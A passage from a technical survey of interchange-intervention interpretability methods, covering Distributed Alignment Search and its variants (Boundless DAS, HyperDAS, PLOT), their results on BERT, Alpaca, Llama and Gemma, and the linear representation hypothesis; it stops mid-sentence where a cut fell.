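The second experiment used BERT, a pretrained language model, and the Monotonicity Natural Language Inference (MoNLI) dataset. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, two sentences that differ in one word. The task is to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation. If people are not playing sitars, it does not follow that they are not playing instruments, because they may be playing other ones.

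The high-level model has two true-or-false variables. One records whether the sentences contain a negation, and the other whether the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word (lexical entailment). The model outputs the relation between the words, reversed if there is a negation.

Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it solved the task perfectly and then searched the vector of one token, a special marker at the start of the input from which BERT makes its final classification. This vector has 768 numbers. At layer 9, the joint alignment reached an IIA of 0.96 with 64 dimensions per variable, 0.99 with 128 and 1.00 with 256. In the last case the remainder also has 256 dimensions. The closest neuron alignment reached only 0.51. (The paper gives brute-force scores for this task as well, but they repeat the scores for hierarchical equality digit for digit, which is probably a copying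 error.)

At layer 7, the joint alignment reached at most 0.67, so one or both variables may not yet be represented at the marker token. At layer 11, the scores were 0.91, 0.92 and 0.86, and the largest blocks scored lowest. Adding dimensions does not always help, because the swap replaces every direction in a block, including any unrelated to the variable.

These results are again the best of three seeds on the training pairs. This is more of a concern here because a full rotation matrix for 768 numbers has 589,824 entries, and DAS trained it on 24,000 examples.

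A rival algorithm with a single variable, the identity of one of the two exchanged words, reached 0.96 at the same layer. So we can't tell from the 1.00 for lexical entailment what the subspace contains.

### Does a variable split into smaller ones?

Suppose a subspace holds the two words themselves and later layers compare them. If we replace all the values in the subspace with those from the source input, we carry over both of the source's words, and therefore the relation between them. The swap succeeds exactly as it would if the subspace held a single true-or-false value for entailment, so we cannot distinguish the two cases by intervening on the whole subspace.

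Geiger and colleagues learn a second rotation inside the subspace they have found, keeping the first rotation fixed. If the k columns of W span the first subspace, they search for a k × (k/2) matrix V whose columns, like W's, are perpendicular and have length 1. The columns of WV then span a subspace of the first with half as many dimensions. The loss is the same as before, but the labels come from a different algorithm, which has a variable for a single word or object.

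For MoNLI, the inner swap replaces the identity of one word. If the base has "dog" in the premise and "mammal" in the hypothesis, the relation is entailment. Replacing "mammal" with "poodle" from another pair should change the relation, because not every dog is a poodle. The network can produce this result only if it still has "dog" available and compares the two words after the point of the swap. The inner search reached an IIA of 0.97 with the two smaller subspaces and 0.98 with the largest. The apparent entailment variable was, in the paper's phrase, a "data structure" made up of two words.

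The result depends on source pairs whose own relation differs from the relation between the new word and the base's premise, because only these pairs can distinguish copying the word from copying the relation. If a general word such as "animal" comes from a pair where it is also the more general word, both kinds of copying lead to the same answer.

For hierarchical equality, the inner search was for the first object, w, inside the subspace for E₁. Its accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.51 in every setting, which is chance. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network represents the relation abstractly, without representing its objects, and that it implements a symbolic algorithm.

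The test does not fully support that conclusion. A search for w in the whole of layer 1 had already reached only 0.49 to 0.52, so a search of part of the layer was unlikely to do better. The inner search also tried only one way of splitting the variable. The subspace could hold something between the objects and the relation, such as the difference between w and x, which is zero when they match. Swapping this difference would carry E₁ from source to base, but a search for w would still fail. A rotation could also miss an object that the network encodes non-linearly, a possibility that Sutter and colleagues later explored on the same task.

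A successful split is therefore more informative than a failed one. If the variable splits, the experimenter has found a finer mechanism and should revise the algorithm. If it does not, the experimenter has ruled out only one finer mechanism, in the form that a rotation could have found. A strong case that the variable is not made up of simpler ones would require several such tests, with different candidates for the smaller variables.

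### Attributes of the same entity

In both 2023 experiments, the algorithm's variables could take any combination of values. *RAVEL* tests a harder case, because facts about the same entity often depend on each other. It covers 23 attributes of five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city's attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

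A typical Cause test uses "Paris is in the continent of" as the base and "Tokyo is a large city" as the source. Swapping the continent subspace at the last token of the city's name should make the model answer "Asia". The Iso test (for "isolate") keeps the same subspace and source but changes the base to "People in Paris speak", and the model should still answer "French". The source sentence only has to mention the city, so that the model's state at that token contains information about Tokyo, and does not have to ask about any attribute.

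Multi-task DAS is *RAVEL*'s name for DAS with the second loss added. For an entity type with n attributes, the loss for attribute A is

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A' \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A').$$

The first term is the ordinary DAS loss. Each term in the sum is the cross-entropy on a question about another attribute, with the base's value as the label. Cities have five of these terms. Because the formula averages them, keeping the other attributes the same has the same total weight as changing the chosen one.

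Despite its name, the method learns a separate W for each attribute instead of dividing one rotation into blocks. It relies on the loss to keep the attributes apart and does not require their subspaces to be perpendicular, so the subspaces may overlap. *RAVEL* tried sizes of up to 2,048 dimensions in a layer of 4,096, and for most attributes the larger sizes, 512 or 2,048, did better. A city has six attributes, but the layer has room for only two perpendicular subspaces of 2,048 dimensions, so subspaces of that size must overlap if more than two attributes use them.

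### How multi-task DAS compares with other methods

The table shows the average of the Cause and Iso scores, in percent, for each method that *RAVEL* tried on Llama2-7B.

| Method | What the swap replaces | New entities | New prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | Everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Directions of greatest variation | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features learned without labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
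| Adversarial linear probe | A subspace from which a classifier can read the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | Neurons chosen by the results of swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | A rotated subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Neuron mask, both losses | Neurons chosen by the results of swaps | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | A rotated subspace | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For both this method and principal components, a linear classifier then selects the features that predict the attribute.

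The most direct evidence for rotation comes from comparing multi-task DAS with the neuron mask trained on the same two losses. Both learn from the same kind of swap, and the main difference is that only DAS can combine neurons into new directions. DAS scores 6.4 points higher on new entities and 11.7 points higher on new templates.

A swap that does nothing averages about 50%, because it leaves every answer as it was and so scores close to 100% on Iso and close to 0% on Cause. Several methods in the table do no better. For the language of a city, for example, the sparse autoencoder scores 91.8% on Iso mainly because its swaps usually fail to change the language, as its Cause score of 5.0% shows.

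Multi-task DAS makes the same trade-off, but less extremely. For cities that did not appear in training, the second loss raises the average Iso score from 51.3% to 89.8%, while the Cause score falls from 73.0% to 57.1%. For a city's country, Iso rises from 30.1% to 82.7% and Cause falls from 83.8% to 65.6%. Ordinary DAS found a subspace that reliably changed the country but usually changed other attributes too. The new subspace changes other attributes much less often, but it fails to change the country in about a third of the tests.

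For verbs, the method hardly works on new entities. Ordinary DAS finds a subspace that copies nearly everything, changing the past tense in 92.0% of tests with an Iso score of 11.9%. The multi-task DAS subspace copies almost nothing, changing the past tense in 1.2% of tests with an Iso score of 88.4%. This is understandable because a verb's other attributes include its third-person form. To answer "sealed" for the past tense and "kicks" for the present, the model would need to represent two verbs at once. The condition that each variable can change separately fails here, and a better training procedure may not be able to fix that.

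Among city attributes, latitude and longitude are hard to separate, as are country and language, whereas language and continent separate fairly well. *RAVEL* found a similar pattern with all five methods that train on labels or swaps, which suggests that the cause lies in Llama2-7B rather than in any one training objective. However, all five methods replace either neurons or linear subspaces, so they could share a limitation.

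A low Iso score can also arise because the model computes one attribute from another. A city's country determines its continent, so if a language model works out the continent from the country in a later layer, changing the country to Japan should also change the continent to Asia. *RAVEL* would count this change as a failure, because it in effect tests an algorithm in which all the attributes are independent. An algorithm that computes the continent from the country would predict the change. To choose between the two algorithms, we would need to know how the model arrives at the continent as well as whether the continent changes.

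### Later results on the benchmark

Researchers have since used the *RAVEL* tests to assess other methods. *SAEBench* (2025) includes them in its evaluation of sparse autoencoders. The swap should make a model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language. *MIB* adopted three of the city attributes (country, continent and language) and included DAS as a baseline. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition based on *MIB*. One team entered the part that includes these attributes and achieved significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

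*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the search by training an additional network, called a hypernetwork. This network receives a description such as "the country of a city", along with the base and source prompts, and chooses which tokens to swap between and which subspace to use. It builds the subspace by reflecting a shared set of perpendicular directions in a mirror whose orientation depends on the description. A reflection keeps the directions perpendicular, so each attribute gets its own valid subspace, here with 128 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions. The subspaces for different attributes need not be perpendicular to each other. The hypernetwork learned very similar ones for latitude and longitude, which fits the difficulty that *RAVEL* had in separating them.

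On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS reached an average of 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS. The table above covers a different language model, so its figures are not comparable with these. Both parts of the score improved for cities, with Cause rising from 55.8% to 70.8% and Iso from 77.9% to 93.9%. Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation. A single hypernetwork for all 23 attributes needed less memory than 23 separate subspaces, but its average was lower, at 80.7%.

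A more powerful search also has more ways to score well without finding the variable. If the hypernetwork had access to the part of the base prompt that specifies which attribute is being asked about, it could swap only when that was the attribute to be changed and otherwise do nothing. It would then get a perfect Iso score even if the model stored all the attributes inseparably. Sun and colleagues hid that part of the prompt from the hypernetwork to prevent this.

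They still left some freedom to read an attribute from one token and write it to another. In the version that scored 84.7%, the hypernetwork mostly read the attribute from the last token of the source's city name and wrote it to the second-last token of the base's. If a variable has one location, the hypernetwork should read and write it there. Sun and colleagues also trained a symmetric version that encourages this, which averaged 76.9%, barely above multi-task DAS. Most of the drop came from verbs, where the combined score fell from about 96% to 63%. For cities, the symmetric version did slightly better than the asymmetric one, so the improvement there does not depend on reading and writing in different places.

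## Choosing where to look and how large the subspace should be

Each run of DAS searches one place in the network for a subspace of one size. The experimenter chooses the layer, the token and the subspace size k before training, and gradient descent then finds the directions. Sutter and colleagues note that the division into blocks stays fixed throughout training. If IIA is low, the variable may be somewhere else or may need more dimensions, and the only way to find out is to train again with other settings.

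The number of runs grows quickly. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, timed a full search for two variables in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers. They tried ten subspace sizes at every layer, using only the last token of the prompt, which took 520 runs and about eight and a half hours. Searching 20 tokens the same way would take 10,400 runs and about a week. Experimenters therefore tend to fix some choices in advance. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, for example, trains a separate alignment at each candidate layer and token, but always with k = 1.

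DAS can also miss a variable when the search is confined to too small a part of the model. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) searched the small language model GPT-2. The model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and it must name Mary. They looked for a variable that records whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. At the last token, a single direction reached an IIA of about 11% in the input to layer 8 and about 70% in its output, so the variable mostly emerges in that layer. Most of it comes from attention, which moves information between tokens and consists of 12 units called heads. But searching the two most important heads together gave an IIA below 20%, and searching each head separately gave 0%, so an experimenter who searched only one head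 at a time would have concluded that the variable was absent.

### Too few dimensions, and too many

Suppose a network stores a variable's three values as the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane, and the later layers respond to whichever corner is nearest. With k = 1, a swap can move the state only along one line. If that line is at an angle θ to the side joining two corners, the swap covers cos²θ of the distance between them, and it must cover more than half to succeed. Any line we choose is at 60 degrees or more to at least one side of the triangle. Along that side the swap covers at most a quarter of the distance, so it fails in both directions. With k = 2, the subspace is the whole plane, and all six swaps between different values succeed.

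Now suppose the layer has a third dimension, perpendicular to the plane, that stores an unrelated variable. With k = 3, every swap copies that variable too. With k = d, every swap copies the whole state.

Between these extremes, a subspace that is somewhat too large may do no harm. In a large layer, gradient descent can often fill the spare dimensions with directions that the later layers ignore, or along which the states hardly vary. IIA then rises until the subspace is big enough and stays level over a wide range of sizes, so it doesn't determine k precisely. In one run on hierarchical equality, Chang and colleagues selected the size by IIA on separate pairs and got ten dimensions for E₁ and four for E₂, although the two variables play the same role in the algorithm. In Gemma, two searches over the same ten sizes at the same layer selected 32 dimensions for a variable in one case and 256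 in the other. We should therefore not take the selected k as a measurement of how many dimensions the variable occupies.

Selecting k on separate pairs matters most when the training set is small. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model compares numbers, reports a case where training on 16 examples gave an IIA of 1.000 on those examples but 0.688 on new ones. The study uses 128 examples instead. It also retrains one of its directions from a second starting point. For two-digit numbers, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99 and the same IIA. For three-digit numbers, the cosine was 0.82, and the IIAs were 0.86 and 0.80. This check takes one extra training run and shows whether the training pairs determine the direction.

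### Learning where each block ends

Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale*, uses gradient descent to learn the size of each block as well as the rotation. The rotation can map any direction in activation space to the first coordinate and any perpendicular direction to the second, so it doesn't matter which coordinates a variable gets. The blocks can therefore be adjacent, and learning their sizes only requires finding the boundaries between them.

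Let variable j have the coordinates between the boundaries b_{j−1} and b_j, with b₀ = 0. The coordinates beyond the last boundary are the remainder. Gradient descent can't adjust a whole number by small amounts, so Boundless DAS allows a boundary to be any real number between 0 and d. It then gives each coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1, which expresses how far the coordinate belongs to variable j:

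$$(M_j)_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_{j-1}}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_j-i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The first factor is close to 1 when i is well above the lower boundary, and the second is close to 1 when i is well below the upper boundary. Their product is therefore close to 1 only inside the block. The temperature β determines how sharp the edges are. The table gives the weights for a layer with eight coordinates and a variable whose boundaries are 0 and 3.5.

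| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 50 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| β = 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training starts with the mask at a temperature of 50 and gradually lowers it to 0.1, a procedure known as annealing. In a layer of 4,096 coordinates, the mask's weight at 50 falls from about 0.9 to 0.1 of its full value over roughly 220 coordinates, and all of them help determine which way the boundary should move. At 0.1, only the coordinates right next to the boundary do. The high temperature is therefore more useful for moving the boundary, but the temperature has to come down before the mask shows where the boundary is. At 0.1, each coordinate is almost entirely in or out.

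The swap during training is a blend. With a separate source for each variable, the altered state satisfies

$$R\,h^{*} = \Big(1-\sum_j M_j\Big)\circ R\,h_{\text{base}} + \sum_j M_j\circ R\,h_{\text{source } j},$$

where ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate with weight 0.26 takes 26% of its value from the source and 74% from the base. No ordinary input need produce such a mixture, so for the evaluation the experimenter rounds every weight to 0 or 1. The formula then describes the same swap as in original DAS.

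*Interpretability at Scale* gives a training loss that consists only of the cross-entropy between the network's output after the soft swap and the algorithm's answer, with no penalty for block size. This loss can therefore push a block to shrink only if the training pairs include swaps that fail because the block carries too much. In the GPT-2 experiments, Wu and colleagues started each block at half of the layer's dimensions and added a boundary loss with twice the weight of the ordinary loss, presumably to penalize wide blocks.

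According to the 2023 paper, DAS needs O(n × m) training runs for n dimensions and m variables, while Boundless DAS needs O(m). For one variable in a layer of 1,024 dimensions, a complete search would take 1,024 runs of DAS but only one of Boundless DAS. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, adds that the original search must try the sizes separately for every variable, whereas Boundless DAS can learn the boundaries for all variables together. In practice nobody tries every size, so the actual reduction in runs is smaller, but skipping sizes risks missing the right one.

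Each run also takes more compute. Original DAS needs only the k columns of W, but a movable boundary requires the full rotation matrix. For ten tokens together, in a model with 4,096 numbers per token, that matrix would have about 1.6 billion entries, more than a single GPU of the time could train. The experimenter also still has to choose the layer and the token. Even so, the method remains in use. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) adopts the annealed mask to avoid searching over k by hand.

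### How Alpaca compares prices

The 2023 paper applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, on a task called price tagging. A typical prompt asks for a yes if the price is between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars and a no otherwise, then gives an amount such as 3.50 dollars. All prices lie between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars, and the two bounds are 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range. Within it, the model was right 85% of the time. The researchers had tried other reasoning tasks and other models of up to 30 billion parameters, but had mostly struggled to find tasks the models could do.

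They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- Left Boundary stores whether the amount is above the lower bound and leaves the rest to the final step.
- Left and Right Boundary stores that fact and also whether the amount is below the upper bound. The answer is yes if both are true.
- Mid-point Distance computes the midpoint between the bounds and checks whether the amount is within half the bracket's width of it. The swap replaces only the midpoint.
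- Bracket Identity stores the two bounds as a single variable and compares the amount with them at the end.

Suppose the base has a bracket of 2.50 to 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, and the source has a bracket of 3.50 to 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. Both amounts are outside their brackets, so both answers are no. The source amount is above its lower bound and the base amount is below its upper bound, so Left Boundary predicts yes after a swap. If the swap carried over the whole bracket instead, 1.50 would still be outside it and the answer would stay no.

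The search covered every fifth layer from 0 to 30 and every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. Each run used 20,000 training pairs and took about an hour and a half on one GPU. The table gives the highest IIA at any layer and token, next to the approximate score with a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
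| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Picking the best result across many places and three seeds raises these figures, but with 1,000 test pairs the increase should be no more than a few points, much less than the gap between 0.86 and 0.72. The 0.90 is higher than the model's own accuracy, which can happen when a swap moves the network into a state from which it answers better.

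The two boundary algorithms also had a clearer pattern across the network. IIA was high at layer 10 on a token shortly after the amount (position 75), dropped over the next four positions, and was high again at the last token in later layers. The researchers conclude that Alpaca finishes the comparisons around position 75 and later copies the results to the last token, where it gives its answer. At position 75 and layer 10, the alignment for both boundaries scored 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with random rotations that kept the learned subspace boundaries.

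The case against the other two algorithms is weaker because the search began at the amount, after the tokens that contain the bounds. If Alpaca stored the bracket at those earlier tokens and looked it up from there, this search would not have found it. The low scores are therefore evidence against a stored bracket or midpoint only in the places searched.

The researchers ran several further tests of whether the alignment worked outside its training conditions. In the first, they trained a new rotation with a fixed bracket of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it with 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the training bracket and 0.95 on the new one, about the same as the model's accuracy on each. A rotation that only captured whether the amount was above 5.49 would probably have scored lower on the new bracket, because amounts between 2.51 and 5.49, about 30% of the range, would have counted as too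 low.

For the alignment with both boundaries, putting irrelevant sentences such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights." in front of the prompt lowered IIA from 0.86 to 0.83. IIA was also 0.83 when the instruction asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". The pattern of scores across layers and tokens still resembled the original, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.92 without the top three layers at the last token, where the network has probably already begun to turn the result into a specific word.

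On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, IIA still reached 0.71. The researchers suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer. They compare the 0.71 with task accuracy on these inputs, which is zero by construction. But guessing between two answers would score about 0.5, so the result is fairly modest evidence for a shared mechanism.

A control experiment trained Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. IIA ranged from 0 to 69% depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The IIA of this alignment fell to zero on every transfer test. The transfer tests therefore distinguished an alignment that had arisen by chance from the one in Alpaca, which passed them.

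In successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the dimensions, and IIA stayed stable while the blocks shrank to that size. That is still some 200 to 400 dimensions for a single true-or-false value. In failed runs, the boundary shrank to zero. The researchers forced the two blocks to be equally wide for simplicity, so we can't tell from the widths whether one comparison needs more dimensions than the other.

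### When the learned subspace is large

Learned blocks can be much wider than in Alpaca. Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS in GPT-2 to look for the position of the repeated name and the identity of the name the model should give. In the attention outputs they examined, the learned block covered 14.88% of the 768 dimensions (about 114) for the position and 46.87% (about 360) for the name.

For the position, Boundless DAS scored about as well as a single direction, so the other 113 or so dimensions in its subspace were largely unnecessary. For the name, it scored better than a 20-dimensional subspace. A name plausibly needs more dimensions because it can take many more values than a position, but 360 may still be far more than necessary. Training moved the boundary only a little from its starting value of 384.

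A more recent search ended with similar sizes. In its study of four-digit addition, where almost all swaps on new pairs failed, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* screened four layers, each at two points in the written calculation. At the best location, the blocks for the carry had 2,137 and 2,102 of 4,096 dimensions. If the boundary started at half the layer here too, it hardly moved. Learned sizes close to one half should make an experimenter suspect that moving the boundary either way brought little benefit in training.

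Training also finds a working subspace more easily when the block is large. Averaged over all k-dimensional subspaces, the projection matrix WWᵀ equals (k/d)I. A random subspace with 47% of the dimensions therefore carries over, on average, 47% of the difference between source and base in any direction that the later layers use. This moves the network's score almost halfway to the source's before any training, and training only has to supply the rest. The random control should therefore be the same size as the learned block, as it was in the Alpaca study.

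If swapping half of a layer's rotated coordinates works on new inputs and on pairs where rival algorithms disagree, the layer contains enough information to set the variable, and the other half can keep its old values. But the swapped block could hold many other things besides the variable. It also doesn't bring us much closer to a short description of the mechanism, since it uses several hundred numbers to represent one value in the algorithm. The experimenter can try to shrink the block by training again with smaller fixed values of k, or with a second rotation inside the block, and see how far IIA falls.

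### A second network that chooses the tokens

Boundless DAS learns the size of the subspace at a given place. HyperDAS takes over a different part of the search, the choice of tokens. Its hypernetwork compares every token of the base with every token of the source and computes a weight G for each pair. It also computes a weight for leaving the base token alone. The weights for each base token b add up to 1, and during training the source state is a weighted average,

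$$\tilde{h}_b = G_{b,\text{self}}\,h_b + \sum_c G_{b,c}\,h^{\text{source}}_c,$$

where c runs over the source's tokens. The ordinary DAS swap then uses this average in place of the state of a single source token. As with the soft mask in Boundless DAS, the average makes a discrete choice differentiable. For testing, HyperDAS keeps a pair of tokens only if its weight is the largest both for that base token and for that source token, and sets the weight to 1.

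A hypernetwork that does well in training, where it can blend source states, may fail when each base token must take its state from only one source token. Sun and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever the weights of one source token, summed over all base tokens, exceed 1. They introduce it halfway through training and gradually strengthen it. Without the penalty, the hypernetwork copied the last token of the source entity into most tokens of the base. When the penalty was too strong, it mixed all the source states together. Both versions scored about 94% with blended swaps, the same as the version with a suitable penalty, but their accuracy fell with discrete swaps.

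The hypernetwork selected different tokens at different layers. In layer 15 of Llama3-8B, it usually altered the tokens of the entity's name, where experimenters had already been looking. In layer 7, its choices were erratic and included the beginning-of-text token. In layer 29, it often altered punctuation in prompts written as structured data. Sun and colleagues note that such tokens were not previously known to store attributes. Alternatively, the hypernetwork may have found tokens that made it easy to steer the answer so close to the output.

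Choosing the tokens was not enough by itself. When Sun and colleagues replaced whole activation vectors at the selected tokens, the average of the Cause and Iso scores for cities fell from 82.4% to 49.1%, about the score of a swap that does nothing. They also had to choose the layer and the subspace size by hand. They trained at every second layer to find the best one, and tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions before settling on 128.

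### Finding the layer by matching effects

PLOT (progressive localization via optimal transport) is designed to find the layer without training a rotation at each one. It starts from the observation that a variable in an algorithm can't be compared directly with a layer in a network, but swapping either one affects the same kind of output.

The method first runs the algorithm on a few hundred or a few thousand pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, it replaces a variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run and records how the output changes. These changes form the variable's effect signature, a vector uᵢ. The method then makes the same kind of swap at each candidate site in the network, using the same pairs, to get a signature vⱼ for each site. A site can be a whole layer, a group of neurons or a group of principal components.

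To match the two collections, Chang and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical theory of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each variable has an equal amount of weight to distribute over the sites, and assigning weight to a site costs more if its signature is very different. The method looks for the non-negative weights Πᵢⱼ that minimize

$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,\lVert u_i-v_j\rVert^2,$$

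plus a term that spreads the weights out and makes the problem easier to solve. In standard optimal transport, every site also has to receive its full share. This works badly if most sites are irrelevant. In Gemma, the standard version assigned one variable to layer 6 with all five random seeds, and swaps there had an accuracy of zero. A version that may leave sites unmatched selected layer 17 or 19, with accuracies of 69 to 78%.

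An experimenter can use the result either to swap the best-matching sites directly, after choosing how many sites to swap and how strongly on separate pairs, or to train DAS only at the layer PLOT selected. Chang and colleagues tried both methods on a small recurrent network that adds four-bit numbers and on Gemma-2-2B answering multiple-choice questions. The variables are the three internal carries in the addition task, and the position and letter of the correct choice in the multiple-choice task.

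| Method | Addition: IIA | Addition: time | Questions: IIA | Questions: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every place | 0.991 | 55 s | 0.896 | 510 min |
| DAS at the place chosen by PLOT | 0.991 | 15 s | 0.875 | 25 min |
| PLOT alone, principal components | 0.936 | 20 s | 0.861 | 68 min |
| PLOT alone, neurons | 0.792 | 20 s | 0.833 | 49 min |

On the questions, the guided version of DAS took about a twentieth as long as the full DAS search and was two points less accurate. PLOT without DAS did surprisingly well on the letter of the correct choice. Using principal components, it scored 0.958, compared with 0.870 for the full DAS search. All the methods used just 200 pairs for fitting, which may be too few for DAS.

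Optimal transport is probably not essential to these time savings. Chang and colleagues tried ranking the sites by how often swapping each one gave the algorithm's answer. On the questions, with neurons, this reached 0.853 in 24 minutes, compared with 0.833 in 49 minutes for the standard version of PLOT and 0.862 in 41 minutes for PLOT with a different kind of signature. A method that learns which principal components to swap, without PLOT, reached 0.857 in 15 minutes. Most of the benefit seems to come from testing the layers quickly before any slow training.

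PLOT also found good groups of individual neurons for hierarchical equality. Its average IIA was 0.993, compared with 0.997 for DAS, and it took 4 seconds instead of 184. In one run it used six neurons for E₁ and five for E₂. This makes the low neuron scores in the 2023 experiments look less conclusive. However, the networks were the same size but had different inputs, and PLOT's strength setting can amplify a difference beyond what an ordinary swap would produce. So we can't tell whether such neurons existed in the original networks.

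Choosing a layer by swapping whole layers could miss the right one when several variables share it. For example, DAS found both E₁ and E₂ in the first layer of the original hierarchical equality networks. Swapping that whole layer would replace both variables and give the source's answer, which doesn't match the effect of replacing either variable alone. A search over smaller parts of the layer could still find the variables.

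## Reasons to restrict the search to linear subspaces

DAS searches only for linear subspaces, whichever layer, token and subspace size the experimenter chooses. Geiger and colleagues define the swap more generally, for any invertible map of the activations, and they point out that training would also work with any invertible, differentiable non-linear map. They use rotations because other maps are harder to implement efficiently.

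Swapping a variable generally takes less computation with a rotation than with a non-linear map. Undoing a rotation takes only a transpose, and swapping one variable needs only the k columns of W. A non-linear map generally has to transform all d coordinates of both states and then transform the altered state back, even when the swap replaces a single coordinate. But this saving is not evidence about how networks store their variables. To trust a search restricted to linear subspaces, we need a reason to expect the variables there, or a reason to prefer this search even if we don't.

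### How transformers read and write

Most language models are transformers, whose layers add to each token's vector instead of replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) describes it as a bottleneck. Every attention step and feed-forward block reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so information about the input can affect the output only by passing through the stream at each layer.

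This design makes linear encoding convenient. Suppose an early layer records a variable by adding aw to the stream, where w is a fixed direction and a depends on the variable's value. A later layer begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix. If r is a row of that matrix and h is the rest of the stream, the result is

$$r\cdot(h+aw) = r\cdot h + a\,(r\cdot w).$$

The variable contributes the same amount whatever else the stream contains, and if r is perpendicular to the other contents, the layer reads only the variable. Storing values around a circle would be more awkward, since the vector needed to move from one value to another depends on the current value. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size, which is called layer normalization. This rescaling would erase a value stored in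 a vector's length but preserve one stored in its direction. However, points on a circle also differ in direction, so this is a stronger reason to prefer directions over lengths than to prefer linear subspaces over curved sets.

The architecture doesn't force linear encoding either, because a non-linear step follows the matrix. Suppose two coordinates of the stream hold a and b, each of which is 1 or −1, and later layers use both a and the product s = ab, which is 1 when a and b match. Two units that set negative values to zero are enough to compute s:

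$$ab = \max(0,\,a+b)+\max(0,\,-a-b)-1.$$

The network can therefore use s as easily as a. But swapping along a single line in this plane can't replace s while reliably leaving a unchanged. Suppose the base is (1, 1) and the source is (−1, −1). Both have the same s, so swapping s should change nothing. Swapping along the diagonal (1, 1) produces (−1, −1), which flips a. Swapping only the second coordinate produces (1, −1), which preserves a but changes s. Swapping the whole plane copies a along with s. A non-linear map from (a, b) to (a, ab) would give s its own coordinate.

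Arora and colleagues infer from the bottleneck that if an input feature affects the output, some token at each layer should have a subspace that encodes it. But the bottleneck shows only that the information is present. The subspace could be the whole activation space, since the example shows that there may be no smaller one that holds the variable by itself.

### A formal version of the hypothesis

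The linear representation hypothesis began as an informal claim that networks represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made it precise for the last step of a language model. In that step, the model compares a vector λ(x) for the context with a vector γ(y) for each possible next token:

$$P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\big).$$

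Park and colleagues distinguish three things researchers had meant by "linear". The first is that word pairs such as "man" and "woman" and "king" and "queen" differ by parallel vectors. The second is that a linear function of the activation measures a concept. The third is that adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept.

The formula for the probabilities connects these meanings. It implies that

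$$\ln\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)^{\top}\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

If all such differences are positive multiples of one direction, a single linear function of λ(x) determines whether the model favors the male or the female word for every pair. Park and colleagues prove that directions among the token vectors are connected in this way to linear probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a concept from the activations. They also connect directions among the context vectors to steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the output.

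### Perpendicular in which geometry?

The same formula creates a difficulty for methods that rely on right angles. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, we can transform the two sets of vectors without changing any of the model's probabilities. If we replace each γ by Aγ and each λ by A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, then

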